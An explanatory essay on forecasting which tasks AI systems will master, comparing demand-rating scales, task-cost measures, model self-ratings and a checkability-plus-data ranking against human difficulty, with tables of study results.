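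A model's abilities are measured on the same scales. If its abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because it has only 2 on the second scale, where the question needs 4. An average of the four scores wouldn't show this gap.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in this way, and 15 language models answered them. For each model, the researchers trained a simple statistical program to predict success from the ratings. They scored the program by AUROC, the chance that it gives a random question the model got right a higher probability of success than a random question the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

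| Method of prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| A language model trained on the text of the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| A statistical summary of the words used | 0.81 | 0.74 |

On entirely unseen benchmarks, the demand ratings scored 0.75, and the other methods did much worse. The drop was largest for reasoning models, which the researchers attribute partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge those models.

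Two later papers give reasons to be careful with such scores. According to *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which covers 415,470 attempts by agents, a similar score can stay high even when the estimates of task difficulty are poor. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor that knew only how hard each task was scored up to 0.945 overall but did no better than chance at telling which attempts at the same task would fail. A forecaster mostly wants to know which tasks are hard, so the second problem matters less here. But some of the 0.75 may come from telling hard benchmarks from easy ones, which is cruder than ranking the questions within each benchmark.

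The program made these predictions about questions it had not seen, but it can't forecast progress, because it needs a model's results on thousands of questions before it can predict anything about that model. To predict how a future model will do, a forecaster would have to project how each ability will grow.

The scales also don't fully replace human difficulty. One of them is the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, and the others describe demands that people would recognise. Human difficulty is most informative among tasks of one kind, so the scales may work because they separate difficulties that a single human ranking mixes together. The first version of the scales covers only text, so it can't rate tasks like reading a clock or doing laundry. It also has no scale for whether tokens hide the letters of a word, so it would probably rate letter counting as easy.

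### Portfolios of features and the cost of a task

*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, a May 2026 proposal by Fulcrum researchers, calls for recording many facts about each task and finding out which ones predict success. These include the time people need with and without AI, the cost of the labour, what someone would pay for the result, and how much information a person had to give the AI along the way. The researchers haven't yet tested the full list, but one feature, the price clients paid, had little to do with how hard AI found the freelance programming jobs in the SWE-lancer benchmark.

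If they had to choose one headline measure, the researchers would add the cost of human work to the cost of AI work. People could then use AI as they normally do while being timed, and an expert's hour would count for more than a beginner's. But a task's cost falls as AI improves. Suppose a programmer needs three hours at $80 an hour and $20 of AI use to finish a task, for a total of $260. If better AI cuts this to one hour and $30 a year later, the total drops to $110, and the measured difficulty of the same task has more than halved. The researchers suggest keeping separate sets of tasks, each priced at a fixed date.

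Measuring only the cost of AI work would create a different problem, because the cost of reaching a given score is finite only if the system can reach it (METR, 2026). The combined cost of human and AI work avoids this, because people can do whatever the AI can't. But when AI can't help at all, the combined cost is human time multiplied by a wage. Folding a shirt takes a person eight seconds, so by this measure it would have counted as one of the easiest tasks.

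There is still a good case for keeping human time as a measure of difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated task difficulty purely from which models succeeded at each task, and found that it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. It also found that task length doubled every six months, which is close to METR's trend. But the agreement may not extend to other kinds of work. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents took more steps on tasks that were harder for people, but their success followed human difficulty less closely because the tasks also required them to see and click accurately. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) suggests that human time may not be the best measure for robotics tasks either.

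### Asking a model how hard a task is

A language model can also rate difficulty directly. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rate how hard questions from 38 tasks would be for a typical language model and, separately, for a typical college graduate. Twelve other models had answered the questions and rated their own performance, including how much effort each question took.

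The study tested how much the models' own ratings added to each of Opus 4.7's two ratings, one of difficulty for humans and one of difficulty for language models. It didn't directly compare how well those two predicted success. On a measure of fit where 0 is no improvement and 0.2 is excellent, self-rated effort added 0.020 to the human rating on the standard tasks, but only 0.008 to the rating for language models. It also added 0.008 when both ratings were included. The rating for language models therefore seems to have covered more of what effort predicts, with the human rating contributing little beyond it.

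This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the rating made for language models was the better predictor on those tasks, because a predictor can overlap with effort without being more accurate overall. On the hard tasks the advantage disappeared, and effort added 0.009 to the rating for language models and 0.007 to the human one.

It is also unclear whether Opus 4.7 was predicting difficulty or recalling past results. Most of the standard tasks come from BIG-Bench, a public benchmark from 2023, so the model may have learned from its training text which of them language models tend to fail. Past results help with forecasting because the same tasks are often hard for different models, but there are none for new tasks, where a forecaster most needs help.

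### Four tasks compared

This table ranks four familiar tasks to show how much another predictor could improve on human difficulty. A rank of 1 means easiest or soonest, and tied tasks get the average of their ranks.

| Task | Human difficulty | Checkability | Existing data | Checkability plus data | Order achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the letters in a word | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Fold mixed laundry as well as a person | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
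| Write a publishable novel | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Win olympiad gold | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The first three columns are judgments. Nearly every adult can count letters and fold clothes, while few could write a publishable novel and fewer still could win an olympiad medal. A program can check a letter count instantly and a numerical answer almost as fast. A camera can check a folded shirt, but someone has to crumple it again before the next attempt. Critics may never agree about a novel. Novels are the most plentiful examples, and recordings of robots folding clothes are the scarcest. The fourth column ranks the tasks by the sum of their checkability and data ranks.

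The olympiad comes first in the last column because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold level in July 2025, each scoring 35 of 42 points according to Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*. Letter counting is second because ChatGPT was still miscounting the r's in "cranberry" in April 2026. Laundry and the novel share last place because robots had not matched people at folding mixed laundry by early 2026 and the novel has no agreed test.

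Human difficulty has a rank correlation of -0.32 with the order in which AI mastered the tasks, compared with 0.89 for checkability and data combined. Models that spell words out may have mastered letter counting before the olympiad. Swapping those two raises the correlation for human difficulty to 0.32 and leaves the other at 0.89. Nearly all of the improvement comes from checkability, which has a correlation of 0.74 or 0.95 by itself, depending on the order used, while data has one of about 0.1 or -0.1.

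These numbers overstate how well the replacement predicts machine difficulty. The tasks are famous partly because they surprised people, and whoever ranked them for checkability and data already knew the results. If the history essay had been included instead of the novel, data would have looked much more useful and checkability less useful.

The replacement also fails on one of the four tasks, letter counting. A program can produce unlimited words, count their letters and grade a model's answers, so by that measure models should have mastered letter counting long before anyone attempted olympiad proofs. Human difficulty leads to the same wrong forecast. A forecaster would have needed to know about tokens, which neither ranking takes into account.

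The novel example shows a different weakness in the rule. If people cannot agree on whether a novel is good enough, nobody can record when AI first wrote one that was. AI will therefore seem to master hard-to-check tasks late, even if it already does them well, which makes the rule look better than it is. Persuasion is a useful exception because researchers found a way to measure it. Each attempt takes a conversation with a real person, so practice is slow and the results are noisy, yet by 2026 AI was more persuasive than champion debaters.

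Forecasters have relied on a similar rule before. In an influential 2013 economics paper that Erdil quotes, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well on problems that people can specify, with criteria for success that "can readily be evaluated". They thought this because programmers then had to write out the steps. Within a decade, language models had learned to write essays by imitating text, without anyone specifying how. Karpathy accepts that the best predictor has changed once, from what people can specify to what they can check. It could change again if developers learn to train AI well on tasks that nobody can score.
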